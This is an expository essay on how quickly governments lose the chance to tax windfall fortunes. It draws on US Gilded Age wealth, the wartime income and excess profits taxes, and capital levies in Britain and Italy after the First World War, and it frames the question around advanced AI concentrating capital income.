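# How quickly the chance to redistribute closes after a technological windfall concentrates wealth

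## What a windfall is, and how the chance to share it can close

Wars, inventions and sudden price rises have often made a small number of people very rich within a few years, and governments have often tried to recover part of the gain. Several European states imposed one-off taxes on private fortunes after the First World War, and more did so after the Second. Japan and South Korea transferred farmland from landlords to tenants. Britain imposed a windfall tax on its privatised utilities, and campaigners in California proposed a tax on billionaires for the November 2026 ballot. Some of the earlier efforts raised large sums and others very little. *One-off wealth taxes* (O'Donovan, 2021) attributes the success or failure of such taxes to their timing, political credibility and design.

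A windfall is a large gain beyond what was needed to prompt the investment or effort behind it. A shipbuilder who would have built the same ships at peacetime prices receives a windfall if a war lets him sell them for three times as much. One who needed the higher price to open a second yard does not, or at least not on the whole gain. Clawback is the state's recovery of part of a gain after private owners have received it. A redistributive option is a measure that a government could still pass, enforce and collect at a given date. It closes when the government can no longer do one of those things at a meaningful scale, which can happen while the law remains in force if the money has gone. An option can also reopen. *Taxation of Capital* (Barro and Chari, 2024), a mathematical treatment of levies on existing wealth, considers the chance that a war or a new constitution leads a government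 to drop its earlier commitments and tax that wealth again.

The prospect of advanced AI, which could do most of the economically valuable work that people do, has revived the question of how quickly the chance to share a windfall closes. If machines did most of that work, the share of national income paid as wages would probably fall, and the share paid to owners of assets (the capital share) would rise. Much of the gain might go to the shareholders of a few companies. Governments that rely on taxing wages would then lose revenue just as more people needed support, and those shareholders would have a great deal of money to spend on politics. Some people want the state to secure a share before any of this happens, while others would wait until the gains are visible. The case for waiting depends on how long governments would keep the power to act.

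### The instruments and the delays

A capital levy is a one-off tax on the wealth a person owns on a fixed date, called the assessment date. Nothing the owner does after that date changes the bill, whereas an annual wealth tax rises and falls with the owner's wealth. An enrichment levy is a one-off tax on the increase in a person's wealth between two dates, such as the first and last days of a war. An excess profits tax applies to profits above a pre-war or normal rate of return, usually while the gains are still coming in.

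Progressive income and inheritance taxes take a larger share of larger incomes and estates. They reach a fortune slowly, as it yields income or passes to heirs. Land reform transfers farmland from large owners to tenants or smallholders, often with some compensation. Under public ownership, the state holds all or part of the asset and receives profit from it directly.

Whatever the instrument, three delays affect how much the state recovers and for how long. The first is the time between the gain and the law. A parliament has to notice the gain, agree that it is excessive and pass a measure, and the owners can follow the debate. The Cambridge economist Pigou (1920), in *A Capital Levy and a Levy on War Wealth*, thought that any British levy was "best done quickly", because delay would add to the difficulties and prolong the uncertainty. A parliament can make up some of the lost time by assessing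 wealth as of a date before the law passed. Belgium passed its levy in October 1945 and taxed wealth as it had stood in October 1944. Backdating works less well on people who have since spent or given away their money, and Pigou accepted that they would need special arrangements.

The second delay is between passing the law and collecting the tax. Tax offices must value private companies, houses and paintings that have no quoted price, and owners can dispute the valuations in court. Legislators also tend to spread the payments over time. After the Second World War, taxpayers had one year to pay the levy in Denmark and thirty years in West Germany, the shortest and longest periods among the postwar levies.

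The third delay, from collection to reversal, is the only one that supporters of the tax want to be long. In 1920 Britain refunded the land taxes that David Lloyd George had introduced as chancellor before the war. O'Donovan recounts that after the 2008 financial crisis Iceland and Ireland both extended temporary taxes on wealth, met a backlash, and let them expire shortly afterwards.

### Four ways an option closes

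The most familiar way for the chance to close is capital flight, in which owners move wealth abroad or hide it at home to escape a tax or confiscation. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2013) describes two common methods. An exporter reports a lower price than the foreign customer paid and keeps the difference abroad, or a saver buys jewellery, which tax inspectors struggle to find. Land cannot be moved and factories rarely are, so the danger depends on what the rich own. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen blamed capital flight and political delay for the poor results of most levies on wealth.

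The chance to share a windfall can also close because the event that justified sharing it recedes. Pigou wrote of war fortunes that "our sense of fitness revolts at seeing any grow fat" in a time of famine and pestilence, and he treated this revulsion as a sound basis for a tax. The revulsion fades, though, and ten years later the profiteer is a respected local employer and many voters have other grievances. Delay also makes it harder to convince taxpayers that a levy will not recur. O'Donovan argues that they believed this of the post-war levies because the cost of a world war was so plainly exceptional, and a government that waits until ordinary times loses that explanation.

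The third way is entrenchment, the use of political influence or law to make later redistribution harder. Owners finance parties and newspapers, or obtain constitutional protection for property. People who are not rich often help them. Many developed democracies have abolished their annual wealth taxes over the past four decades, and O'Donovan notes that tax rises are often unpopular even when they fall on the wealthy.

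Last, inflation or weak administration can quickly reduce a tax's revenue to very little, even while the tax remains in force. Suppose private owners hold wealth of 100 and the government promises a levy of 30 per cent. Before the assessment date, the owners hide a fifth of their wealth, so officials find 80 and the bill is 24. The law allows three equal yearly payments, the first a year after assessment, and prices rise by 50 per cent a year.

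| Payment | Money received | Price level (assessment date = 1) | Value at assessment-date prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 8 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| After 2 years | 8 | 2.25 | 3.6 |
| After 3 years | 8 | 3.375 | 2.4 |
| Total | 24 | | 11.3 |

The treasury ends up with about 11 of the promised 30 in real terms, although nobody has repealed anything. Concealment accounts for 6 of the loss and inflation for nearly 13. If lawsuits over valuation delayed every payment by two more years, the real yield would fall to 5.

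Governments accept instalments because they fear that taxpayers would otherwise sell houses and shares all at once and cause a crash. Pigou thought this fear was misplaced when a levy repaid war debt, because the repaid bondholders would have about as much money to invest as the taxpayers had securities to sell. He also proposed that the Treasury accept securities in place of cash. Payment in company shares has a further advantage when prices are rising, because shares may hold their value better than a fixed sum of money.

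### The case for closing an option on purpose

In theory, a surprise levy transfers money without otherwise harming the economy. Keen (2013), in *Once And For All*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, compares it to leaving $40 on the kitchen table at night and finding $30 in the morning, with a note from the government thanking you for the tax. You could not have avoided the loss, and you have no reason to work or save differently tomorrow. That holds only if you did not see the levy coming and are certain it will never happen again. Keen doubts that governments can meet either condition, because new taxes take time to prepare and the risk of another levy discourages saving. He concludes that real levies are likely to be "very distorting".

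The time-consistency problem underlies the second condition. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) sets out the problem in general form. A policy may be the best one to announce in advance but no longer the best once people have acted on the announcement. The paper's simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but people know it will pay for dams once the houses exist, so they build.

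The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), works through a version about capital. A government must raise a sum G per person by taxing income from capital, K, at a rate θ and income from labour, L, at a rate τ:

θK(θ) + τL(τ) = G

Each kind of income shrinks as the tax on it rises. People decide how much to save in the first year and how much to work in the second. A government that could bind itself would set both tax rates in the first year, with the higher rate on whichever income shrinks less. If it cannot bind itself, it can reset the rates in the second year. By then the savings already exist and no tax can reduce them, but a tax on wages still discourages work. The least harmful choice is then to take all the income from capital before taxing wages. Savers see this in advance and save nothing. K falls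 to zero, the equation becomes τL(τ) = G, and the wage tax has to raise the entire sum. Everyone ends up worse off than under a binding promise, even though the government wanted only what was good for its citizens.

No real country has stopped saving altogether, and the model's citizens are identical, so it has no rich minority to tax. But the model shows the direction of the effect, which gives a government a reason to give up some of its own power. *Time Consistency*, a primer from Money and Banking, describes several ways to do so, including a long record of fair treatment, legal limits on public debt and treaties that protect foreign investors.

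*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) offers the best-known historical evidence that such limits benefit the state. In 1617 James I of England borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. North and Weingast infer that people were willing to lend because they now expected the state to honour its agreements.

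England was also at war with France for most of those nine years, so the government wanted to borrow far more than before. Debt figures also measure lending to the state rather than investment in farms and workshops. The importance of 1688 is disputed. Murrell's *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development* (2009), whose subtitle refers to the "insignificance" of the English Bill of Rights, contrasts North and Weingast's account with that of Friedrich Hayek, who saw the changes as more a summary than a new design. North and Weingast also note that the new institutions, which reassured lenders, greatly increased wealth holders' control over the government, because Parliament represented them and could veto whatever threatened them.

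Critics of such limits reply that they protect all gains, including those that were not needed as an incentive. Pigou made a version of this argument about British war fortunes. He conceded that a general capital levy might discourage saving, since no government can stop its successors from repeating it, though he thought decades of high taxes would do more damage. He argued that a levy on war wealth could not discourage peacetime saving, because war wealth cannot arise in normal times. Barro and Chari's model supports a similar conclusion. If a state could separate old capital from new, it could tax the income from the old at 100 per cent for ever, which would amount to a levy on existing wealth alone. If it cannot separate them, the tax also discourages new investment.

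Technological fortunes are harder to separate in this way than war fortunes. Kydland and Prescott observe that once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to refuse it a patent, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent. Similarly, an investor who backs ten companies and expects nine to fail needs a very large return from the tenth. Part of what later looks like a windfall may have been the reward that attracted the investment.

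War profits raised the same difficulty in a milder form. Britain had kept its wartime excess profits duty below 100 per cent so that firms would go on making an effort, and opponents of a later levy said that taking the rest would be a breach of faith. Pigou answered that the government had made no explicit promise and that much war profit had escaped the duty. He thought most people would object if the state took everything the duty had left, but not if it took a part.

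## American industrial fortunes and the war taxes, 1870 to 1945

The American railway, oil and steel fortunes are the longest case of wealth from new technology that a government later tried to redistribute. Congress taxed their owners in 1894, but the courts struck down the tax, and Congress did not tax them heavily until 1917. By then Cornelius Vanderbilt, the railway owner, had been dead for forty years, and John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, had been retired for twenty.

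### The size of the fortunes

The American economy grew quickly after the Civil War. In the estimates that Geloso (2025) collects, output per person rose by 2.1 per cent a year between 1870 and 1900. Unskilled workers' pay rose by 1.3 or 1.4 per cent a year and farm workers' pay by only 0.5 per cent, although a broader measure of workers' compensation nearly kept pace with output per person.

Rockoff (2008), in *Great Fortunes of the Gilded Age*, studied a list of 4,050 millionaires that the *New York Tribune* printed in 1892. They made up about 0.03 per cent of households and owned roughly $3 million each, equivalent to more than half a billion dollars each in 2007 relative to output per person. A quarter had made their money in manufacturing, a fifth had inherited it, 12 per cent had made it in wholesale trade, and about 9 per cent each had made it in finance and real estate.

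Rockoff connects many of these fortunes to continuous-flow production, in which raw materials moved without a break through a series of machines. James Duke's machines turned tobacco and rolls of paper into cigarettes, while cigar makers still rolled by hand. Factories like Duke's needed a national market, which the railways provided. Most of the very richest Americans of the period had built or financed railways. Roos, writing for History.com, puts Vanderbilt's fortune at $108 million in 1877, or about 1.1 per cent of the country's gross national product. Andrew Carnegie received about $225 million when he sold his steel company in 1901. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at around $900 million in 1913, a little over 2 per cent of a year's national output.

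It is less certain that wealth in general became more concentrated, because the federal government taxed neither incomes nor estates for most of the period and so collected few figures. In Massachusetts, which has the best records, the richest 1 per cent of households raised their share of taxable wealth from 27 per cent in 1870 to 37 per cent in 1900. Sutch (2017), in *The One Percent across Two Centuries*, found from a sample of the 1870 census that the richest 1 per cent of American households held 27.8 per cent of the nation's wealth. Counting individual adults instead of households gives 39.8 per cent for the same year, slightly more than the 38 per cent that estate tax returns give for individuals in 1916. The individual figure for 1870 probably overstates the inequality between families, since fewer than 2 per cent of wives reported any wealth of their own. Still, the national evidence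 for a steep rise is weaker than the Massachusetts evidence.

It is also unclear how much of this wealth was a windfall. A 1946 study by the historian Chester Destler, cited by Rockoff, examined 43 of the so-called robber barons. Destler judged three of them genuinely innovative and credited six more with improving technology or processes. He found that 38 had contributed something if new methods in business, advertising and finance are counted. The *Tribune* suspected that tariffs on foreign goods had made the millionaires, and its list marks those who worked in protected industries. A steelmaker who would have built the same mill at world prices owed part of his fortune to the tariff, but the list does not identify which steelmakers those were.

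One objection to taxing such fortunes is that they break up by themselves. Kalsi and Ward (2025), in *The Gilded Age and Beyond*, followed tens of millions of people through the censuses from 1850 to 1940. Of those in the richest 1 per cent, 72 per cent had dropped out ten years later, and 93 per cent of the grandchildren of men in that group never reached it. Kalsi and Ward inferred wealth from property values and the number of live-in servants, so some of this movement may be measurement error, although a check with better Norwegian data found similar turnover. Still, 13.5 per cent of the grandchildren of the richest 0.1 per cent reached the top 1 per cent, more than thirteen times the average chance. Wealth can also stay concentrated while the people who hold it change. In the series that Kalsi and Ward quote, the richest 1 per cent held 48.7 per cent of American wealth in 1929.

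### The tax of 1894 and the Supreme Court

In the 1880s the federal government raised most of its revenue from tariffs and from duties on alcohol and tobacco. These taxes took a larger share of a labourer's income than of a banker's, because labourers spent nearly everything they earned. The Civil War income tax had lapsed in 1872. In 1894 Congress cut some tariffs and, in the same law, introduced a 2 per cent tax on incomes above $4,000, which only a small minority of Americans earned.

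Charles Pollock, who owned ten shares in the Farmers' Loan and Trust Company of New York, sued to stop the company from paying the 1894 income tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states in proportion to their population. Pollock's lawyers argued that a tax on rent or dividends was in substance a tax on the land or shares themselves, and therefore direct. One of them, Joseph Choate, also told the Supreme Court that the tax was communistic. In April 1895 the Court accepted the argument for rent from land but split four to four on other questions, because one justice was ill. After a rehearing in May, it struck down the whole income tax by five votes to four. The majority did not want to keep the tax on wages without the tax on property income.

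In theory, Congress could have passed the income tax again and apportioned it among the states by population. Suppose two states have a million residents each, but total income is $200 million in one and $100 million in the other. A federal tax of $4 million would have to raise $2 million from each state, so the rate would be 1 per cent in the richer state and 2 per cent in the poorer one. Legislators who wanted to tax the rich would not have voted for a tax with higher rates in poorer states.

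*Pollock v. Farmers' Loan* therefore blocked the income tax unless the Constitution was amended or the Court reversed itself. In 1909 enough members of Congress favoured a new income tax that conservative Republicans feared losing the vote. Nelson Aldrich, who led them in the Senate, agreed to a small tax on company profits and to a constitutional amendment, which he expected the states to reject. The states ratified it, and the Sixteenth Amendment came into force in February 1913, eighteen years after the ruling. It allows Congress to tax incomes from any source without dividing the tax among the states by population.

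The tax that followed was mild, with a top rate of 7 per cent that applied only to income above $500,000 a year, according to Carasso and Steuerle's *A Brief History of the Top Tax Rate*. In September 1916 Congress added an estate tax, which exempted the first $50,000 and rose to 10 per cent on the part above $5 million. Kalsi and Ward think the estate tax passed mainly because of the cost of the First World War, though they add that Americans had long worried about inherited fortunes. The United States had not yet entered the war but was already paying for a larger army and navy.

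### Why the break-up of Standard Oil made Rockefeller richer

According to American Heritage, Standard Oil's owners invented the trust in 1882 to get around state laws against owning businesses in more than one state. Courts and lawmakers forced the trust to dissolve in 1892, at least on paper, but the business continued as a holding company, a firm that exists to own shares in other firms. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the holding company was an illegal monopoly and ordered it to split into 34 companies.

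The order to break up Standard Oil changed who controlled the refineries and pipelines but not who owned them. Every shareholder received a proportionate stake in each of the 34 resulting companies, so Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, now owned about a quarter of each. Nobody had to sell shares or pay the state. The shares rose sharply as investors saw separate accounts that Standard Oil had kept secret, and as Americans bought cars that needed petrol. Rockefeller's fortune peaked two years after he lost the case. Competition among the 34 companies might have reduced their profits in the long run, but at first most of them stayed in their old territories.

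The new income tax did not apply to this gain unless he sold his shares. In 1916 one of the successor firms, Standard Oil of California, paid a dividend in additional shares. Myrtle Macomber, a shareholder, paid the tax on hers under protest and sued for a refund. The Supreme Court ruled for her in 1920, again by five votes to four, holding that she had not yet received any income. A fortune could therefore grow for decades inside a company without the owner owing income tax on the growth.

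The estate tax missed most of Rockefeller's fortune. The United States had no gift tax until 1924, and by 1922, according to American Heritage, he had given about a billion dollars to his family and to charity and kept only about $20 million. When he died in 1937, the top estate tax rate was 70 per cent, but most of the fortune had passed to his son and his foundations years before.

### Top rates in two wars

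The wars brought the heavy taxes on the largest incomes that forty years of agitation had not. The table shows the tax rate on the last dollar of those incomes, taken from FRED's *U.S. Individual Income Tax* (2021), a series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis publishes from the tax authorities' records.

| Year | Top US income tax rate (per cent) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 7 | First tax under the Sixteenth Amendment |
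| 1916 | 15 | Military build-up |
| 1917 | 67 | Entry into the First World War |
| 1918 | 77 | Peak of the war effort |
| 1921 | 73 | Third year of peace |
| 1925 | 25 | End of the postwar cuts |
| 1932 | 63 | Depression and falling revenue |
| 1936 | 79 | Roosevelt's first term |
| 1944 | 94 | Peak of the Second World War |
| 1952 | 92 | Korean War |
| 1963 | 91 | Last year before the Kennedy and Johnson cuts |
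| 1965 | 70 | Cuts complete |
| 1982 | 50 | Reagan's first tax law in force |
| 1988 | 28 | Reagan's second tax law in force |

The top rate often applied to very few people. In 1941 the 81 per cent rate began at an income of $5 million, according to the notes to the FRED series. Historians often repeat that when Congress introduced the $5 million bracket in the 1930s, it applied to only one taxpayer, John D. Rockefeller Jr.

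### Excess profits taxes

Both countries also taxed company profits above a normal level, and these taxes raised far more than the top brackets of income tax did. Britain introduced its excess profits duty in 1915. A firm could take as its standard the average profit of the best two of its last three years before the war, and it paid duty on profits above that. The rate began at 50 per cent, rose to 60, and reached 80 in 1917. A firm with a standard of £10,000 that made £40,000 in 1917 owed duty on £29,800, after a £200 allowance. It paid £23,840 and kept £16,160, still well above its peacetime profit. In the financial year 1918–19 the duty raised about £285 million, more than a third of Britain's tax revenue.

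At a tax rate of 80 per cent, a pound spent on repairs, advertising or a director's bonus cost a firm's owners only four shillings, so many firms spent freely and reported less profit. The law also let a firm reclaim duty if its profits later fell below the standard, and the Treasury had to give some of the money back when the postwar boom collapsed in 1920 and 1921.

The American tax of 1917 was based on a company's invested capital rather than on its past profits alone. It allowed a return of 7 to 9 per cent on that capital, plus $3,000, and taxed the rest at rates from 20 to 60 per cent. A company that earned $400,000 on capital of $1 million, with an allowance of 9 per cent, owed about $119,000. If its accountants could show that the capital was really $2 million, it owed about $48,000. Companies therefore had a strong incentive to claim high values for patents, goodwill and old buildings,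 and the tax authorities spent years arguing with them. The tax raised about $2.5 billion on profits made in 1918. Congress repealed it from the start of 1922, and refunds to large companies became a political scandal later in the decade.

In the Second World War, Britain taxed excess profits at 60 per cent from 1939 and 100 per cent from 1940. The 100 per cent rate gave firms no reason to cut costs, so in 1941 the government promised to return a fifth of the money after the war. The American tax began in 1940 and reached 95 per cent in 1944, also with a partial refund. At its peak it raised around $10 billion a year. From 1942 the US government could also reopen military contracts and recover profits it considered excessive. Congress ended the excess profits tax a few months after Japan surrendered, and Britain ended its own at the close of 1946. Both governments designed these taxes to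 reach gains as they arose, and neither kept them long enough to reach the wealth that owners had already accumulated. Some European states taxed such wealth directly after the war.

### What rich people actually paid

The top income tax rate of 94 per cent applied only to income above a threshold, and much of what the rich gained never appeared on a tax return as ordinary income. The rate therefore does not mean that anyone paid 94 per cent of his income in tax.

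For the First World War the gap was fairly small. Sutch cites figures showing that Americans with incomes above $1 million paid an average of more than 70 per cent, until cuts lowered the average to 43 per cent in 1924 and 24 per cent in 1925. The British evidence is similar. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) reproduces estimates from 1943 of all taxes, including those on goods, as a percentage of income.

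| Annual income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 |
| £1,000 | 5.2 | 16.9 | 11.8 | 32.2 |
| £10,000 | 8.0 | 42.5 | 39.1 | 68.3 |
| £50,000 | 8.4 | 50.6 | 56.7 | 90.7 |

Before the First World War, a very rich person in Britain paid a slightly larger share of income in tax than a labourer did. Five years later, the rich person's share was about five times as large. Britain largely kept this gap in tax rates during the interwar years, but the United States did not.

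These figures cover reported income, and the rich could choose what to report. The number of Americans reporting incomes above $300,000 fell from 1,296 in 1916 to 246 in 1921. Andrew Mellon, a banker and industrialist who became US Treasury secretary in 1921, argued that high tax rates had driven the rich to put their money into state and city bonds, whose interest was free of federal tax, and that a lower rate would raise more revenue. The 1921 slump caused part of the fall, and Mellon stood to gain personally from the tax cuts he proposed. But the rich could avoid tax by buying these bonds, and they could easily keep profits out of their reported income by leaving them inside a company.

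Capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, became another way to avoid high income tax rates. *Personal Exemptions and Individual Income Tax Rates, 1913-2002* dates their special treatment in the tax code to 1922. From 1942 until the late 1960s the rate on gains from assets held for some time was around 25 per cent. A man who received $1 million in dividends and made $4 million by selling shares in 1955 would have owed at most about $1.9 million in federal income tax, or 38 per cent, although the top rate was 91 per cent. If he had kept the shares, he would have owed nothing on the $4 million. Wealthy British families avoided inheritance taxes much as Rockefeller did. WEALTHPOL's *The rise and fall of inheritance taxation in advanced democracies* quotes Roy Jenkins, a former chancellor, as saying that the people who paid were those who "distrust their heirs more than they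 dislike the Inland Revenue". Other families gave their wealth away early or used trusts.

In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the opening chapter of their 2016 book, however, Scheve and Stasavage report that top statutory rates follow the income tax actually paid fairly well, with some important exceptions, in six countries for which they have long records. Piketty and Saez (2003), in *Income Inequality in the United States, 1913–1998*, accept that tax changes lead people to shift income, sometimes between companies and individuals. They argue that this shifting explains sudden jumps in the figures, but that the long fall and rise of top incomes was a real economic change.

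### Did conscription make the difference?

To explain why the wars mattered so much, Scheve and Stasavage collected top income tax rates in twenty countries from 1800 to 2013, mostly from the original laws, and compared countries that raised mass armies with countries that did not. *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of their book, reports that between 1913 and 1920 the average top rate rose from 4 to 63 per cent in countries that mobilised for the First World War and from 10 to 17 per cent in the others. The increase was 52 percentage points larger in the countries that mobilised.

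That comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved together. To take account of other differences, Scheve and Stasavage also estimated an equation for the whole period, with the data in five-year steps:

T(i,t) = α + ρT(i,t−1) + β₁D(i,t−1) + β₂W(i,t−1) + γX(i,t−1) + θ(t) + ε(i,t)

T is the top rate in country i in period t. D records whether all men could vote, W whether the country was fighting a mass war, and X other features such as national income and the party in power. θ captures anything that affected all the countries at once, and ε is whatever remains. The estimate of β₂ was about 15 points. Replacing the previous tax rate with a fixed allowance for each country gave about 17. Extending the vote had no reliable effect. *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) had already found that neither universal suffrage nor left-wing government brought large tax increases without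 a war, and *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012) reached a similar result for inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000.

With ρ estimated at about 0.79, roughly 79 per cent of a wartime increase in rates would remain after five years, 62 per cent after ten, and half after about fifteen, if nothing else changed. American rates fell much faster than that after 1918 and much more slowly after 1945.

Scheve and Stasavage argue that people will support heavy taxes on the rich when they believe that the state has already favoured the rich in some other way. In both world wars governments conscripted young men but not capital, and the owners of capital also sold to the army at high prices, so a tax could look like compensation. Scheve and Stasavage coded speeches on income tax in the British Parliament and found that less than 6 per cent of the fairness arguments were about compensation before the First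 World War, against 62 per cent once it had begun. In Canada the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, amid calls for the "conscription of wealth", and brought in an income tax bill in July.

Daniel Hemel, a law professor, accepts the timing but doubts the explanation. If conscripts deserved compensation, he points out, everyone who stayed at home owed it, including clerks and shopkeepers. British rates peaked in 1920 and 1921, after the fighting had stopped. In the 1960s many of the men paying American rates of around 90 per cent had themselves fought in the Second World War, so the tax was hardly a payment from those who had been spared. Hemel suggests that the argument for compensation may have mattered less than bargaining power. Armies of that era needed huge numbers of men, and the poor and the middle class supplied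 them, so politicians had to offer something in return. He does not claim to know which account is right and admits that his own does no better at explaining why high rates lasted.

A simpler explanation is that governments needed the money. Scheve and Stasavage reply that the countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most. They also reject the idea that war weakened the rich politically by ruining them, since Britain and the United States, which suffered little destruction, raised rates as much as France did. Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, explains the same pattern differently. He finds that countries with badly damaged factories and cities raised top rates much less, because voters and politicians feared discouraging the investment needed for rebuilding. West Germany after 1945 is his main example. Dorr and Shin (2020), in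 *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and concluded that mass warfare increased taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it. The United States in 1944 fits this conclusion poorly, since its factories were intact, its rich were the richest in the world, and its top rate was 94 per cent.

The best test of the fairness argument compares places within one country, since they share the same national debt. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, matched the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers killed in the First World War to 509 constituencies in England and Wales. Left-wing parties gained 0.47 points of the vote between 1918 and 1935 for each additional percentage point in the death rate of local conscripts. Members of Parliament from places with heavy losses were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest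 among Conservatives, who usually opposed them. Tchaouchev calculates that a death rate about three points higher would have given the left another 91 seats across the period's seven general elections. That is about 13 seats per election, a modest number but enough to worry a party with a thin majority. He does not rule out that debt also pushed tax rates up.

The United States is the most obvious exception to the rule that large tax increases on the rich come with war. In 1932, when the country had only a small army, Congress raised the top income tax rate from 25 to 63 per cent because the Depression had left the Treasury short of money. The only larger one-year increase was in 1917. Scheve and Stasavage estimate an average over twenty countries, so a single exception does not refute their finding, but it does count against the historian Walter Scheidel's stronger claim that only violence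 on a huge scale reduces inequality of wealth.

### How long the high rates lasted

Congress kept the top income tax rate above 70 per cent for three years after the First World War. Mellon then persuaded it to cut the rate to 25 per cent by 1925, and Sutch suggests that the cuts may help to explain why wealth became much more concentrated during the 1920s. But the stock market boom would have enriched the people who owned most of the shares even without the tax cuts.

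The second episode lasted far longer. The top rate never fell below 70 per cent from 1936 to 1980, or below 82 from 1942 to 1963. One likely reason is that the federal government did not shrink back to its old size. During the war it had begun to collect income tax from most workers, and it soon had to pay for another war in Korea and an expensive army in Europe. Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) reprints a summary by the economist Juliana Londoño Vélez, who found that wars in which more than 2 per cent of the population served substantially raised top rates, and that the increases outlasted the fighting.

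The high top rates of tax did not last. In the countries Scheve and Stasavage study, government revenue rose from 20 per cent of national output in 1950 to 43 per cent by the end of the period, while top rates fell. They do not think fear of harming the economy explains the fall, because opponents of high taxes had made that argument since the nineteenth century. Nor do they find that countries with freer movement of capital had lower top rates on personal income. Genschel and colleagues, who study inheritance taxes in 87 countries, note that capital also crossed borders easily in the nineteenth century, before most of these taxes had risen. On Scheve and Stasavage's account, the argument for taxing the rich to compensate for others' wartime sacrifice lost its force. Voters with no memory of conscription did not see why the rich owed them anything special, and references to equal sacrifice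 faded from parliamentary debate.

American top tax rates do not neatly track the country's wars. The top income tax rate stayed at 91 per cent for a decade after the Korean War ended, then came down to 70 just as the United States was sending large numbers of conscripts to Vietnam. Tax avoidance plausibly explains part of this. By the 1960s few people paid anything like 91 per cent, so a cut cost the Treasury little and the rich had less to justify. In the 1986 law that led to the 28 per cent rate, Congress openly traded lower rates for closing many tax shelters and taxing capital gains like other income. Within a few years it restored a lower rate for capital gains, but it did not bring back the old top rates on income.

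The richest 1 per cent of American households owned about 30 per cent of the country's wealth from the war until 1960, 24 per cent at the end of the 1970s and 42 per cent by 2012, in the series that Sutch prefers. Saez and Zucman (2014), in *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913*, attribute nearly all of the increase to the richest 0.1 per cent, whose share rose from 7 per cent in 1979 to 22 per cent in 2012, almost its 1929 level. Later revisions show a smaller increase, with the top 1 per cent owning 34.9 per cent in 2022. Taxes are only one of several causes, and Saez and Zucman stress the rapid growth of top incomes and a widening gap in how much people save.

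Scheve and Stasavage expect no return to the old tax rates, because drones and precision weapons have made mass armies unnecessary. In *Taxing the Rich*, a review on Bet On It, the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan treats this as the best news for liberty in any recent book. Hemel is less sure that the past is a guide. He observes that someone writing a history of taxation in 1900 would have had every reason to conclude that democracies never tax the rich heavily.

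## Capital levies after the First World War

Excess profits taxes covered only a small part of the cost of the war. Britain's national debt rose from about £650 million in 1914 to more than £7 billion in 1919, and the other warring states had borrowed heavily too. Many of the lenders had profited from the war, and taxpayers would owe them interest for decades. Supporters of a capital levy wanted to use it to pay off the debt.

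A man with £100,000, including £40,000 in war bonds paying 5 per cent, could pay a 20 per cent levy by handing over £20,000 of the bonds for the Treasury to cancel. He would lose £1,000 a year in interest, but the Treasury would no longer have to raise that £1,000 in taxes, some of which he paid himself. The levy would therefore cost the rich as a group less than it seemed to. A surgeon with high fees and few savings would gain, because taxes on his income could fall, while a widow living on her investments would probably lose.

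The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued for a levy in 1918 and became finance minister the next year. British economists debated the idea in the *Economic Journal* in the summer of 1918, and Pigou supported it. Some conservatives also preferred a levy to revolution. The Bolsheviks had seized private property in Russia, and communists briefly took power in Budapest and Munich in the spring of 1919. The argument that the rich owed compensation for other people's wartime sacrifice also appeared in Italy, Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland, according to Kędrzyński (2023) in *Modernization of the Fiscal System*.

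### Britain's long debate

In November 1917 Andrew Bonar Law, the Conservative chancellor, told a trade union delegation that a capital levy might suit the wealthy better than decades of high income tax. In 1920 a parliamentary committee examined a levy only on wealth gained during the war. Officials thought it could raise £500 million, but the cabinet rejected it that June, as the postwar boom was ending.

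The Labour Party promised a levy on fortunes above £5,000 in the elections of 1922 and 1923. When it took office in January 1924, it held fewer than a third of the seats in the House of Commons and depended on Liberal votes. It referred the question to a committee on the national debt, which advised against a levy in 1927. By then prices had fallen by about a third since 1920, so the debt was a heavier burden on taxpayers than when the cabinet first refused a levy. This strengthened the financial case for a levy, but political support for it had weakened.

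### Italy

Italy's government announced its plan for a capital levy in September 1919. The draft set rates from 5 to 40 per cent. Payment was due on 1 January 1920, but taxpayers could ask to spread it over four to eight years. The decree of 24 November cut the top rate to 25 per cent and allowed thirty annual payments. In April 1920 the government raised the top rate to 50 per cent and shortened the payment period to twenty years for owners of land and buildings, and to ten for people who held mostly other assets.

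Spreading the payments made the levy work more like an income tax. Someone who owed 25 per cent of his wealth over thirty years paid about 0.8 per cent of it a year. If his property yielded 5 per cent, he could pay with a sixth of that income and never sell anything. Luigi Einaudi, an economist and later Italy's president, called the result a super-tax on income. Unlike an ordinary income tax, though, it depended on what a person had owned in 1919.

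Italy also passed an enrichment levy on wartime gains, at rates that rose with the increase over a person's pre-war wealth. Under the first version, someone whose fortune had doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 lire would have owed about 44,500 lire before reliefs. Officials had to establish what each taxpayer had owned in both August 1914 and December 1919, which was much harder than valuing an estate once. The statistician Corrado Gini blamed the retreat from a true levy on "the impossibility of carrying out with celerity a valuation of wealth". He reported that foreigners moved most of their property out of Italy at the end of 1919. The government then exempted foreign deposits in Italian banks, and the money came back almost at once.

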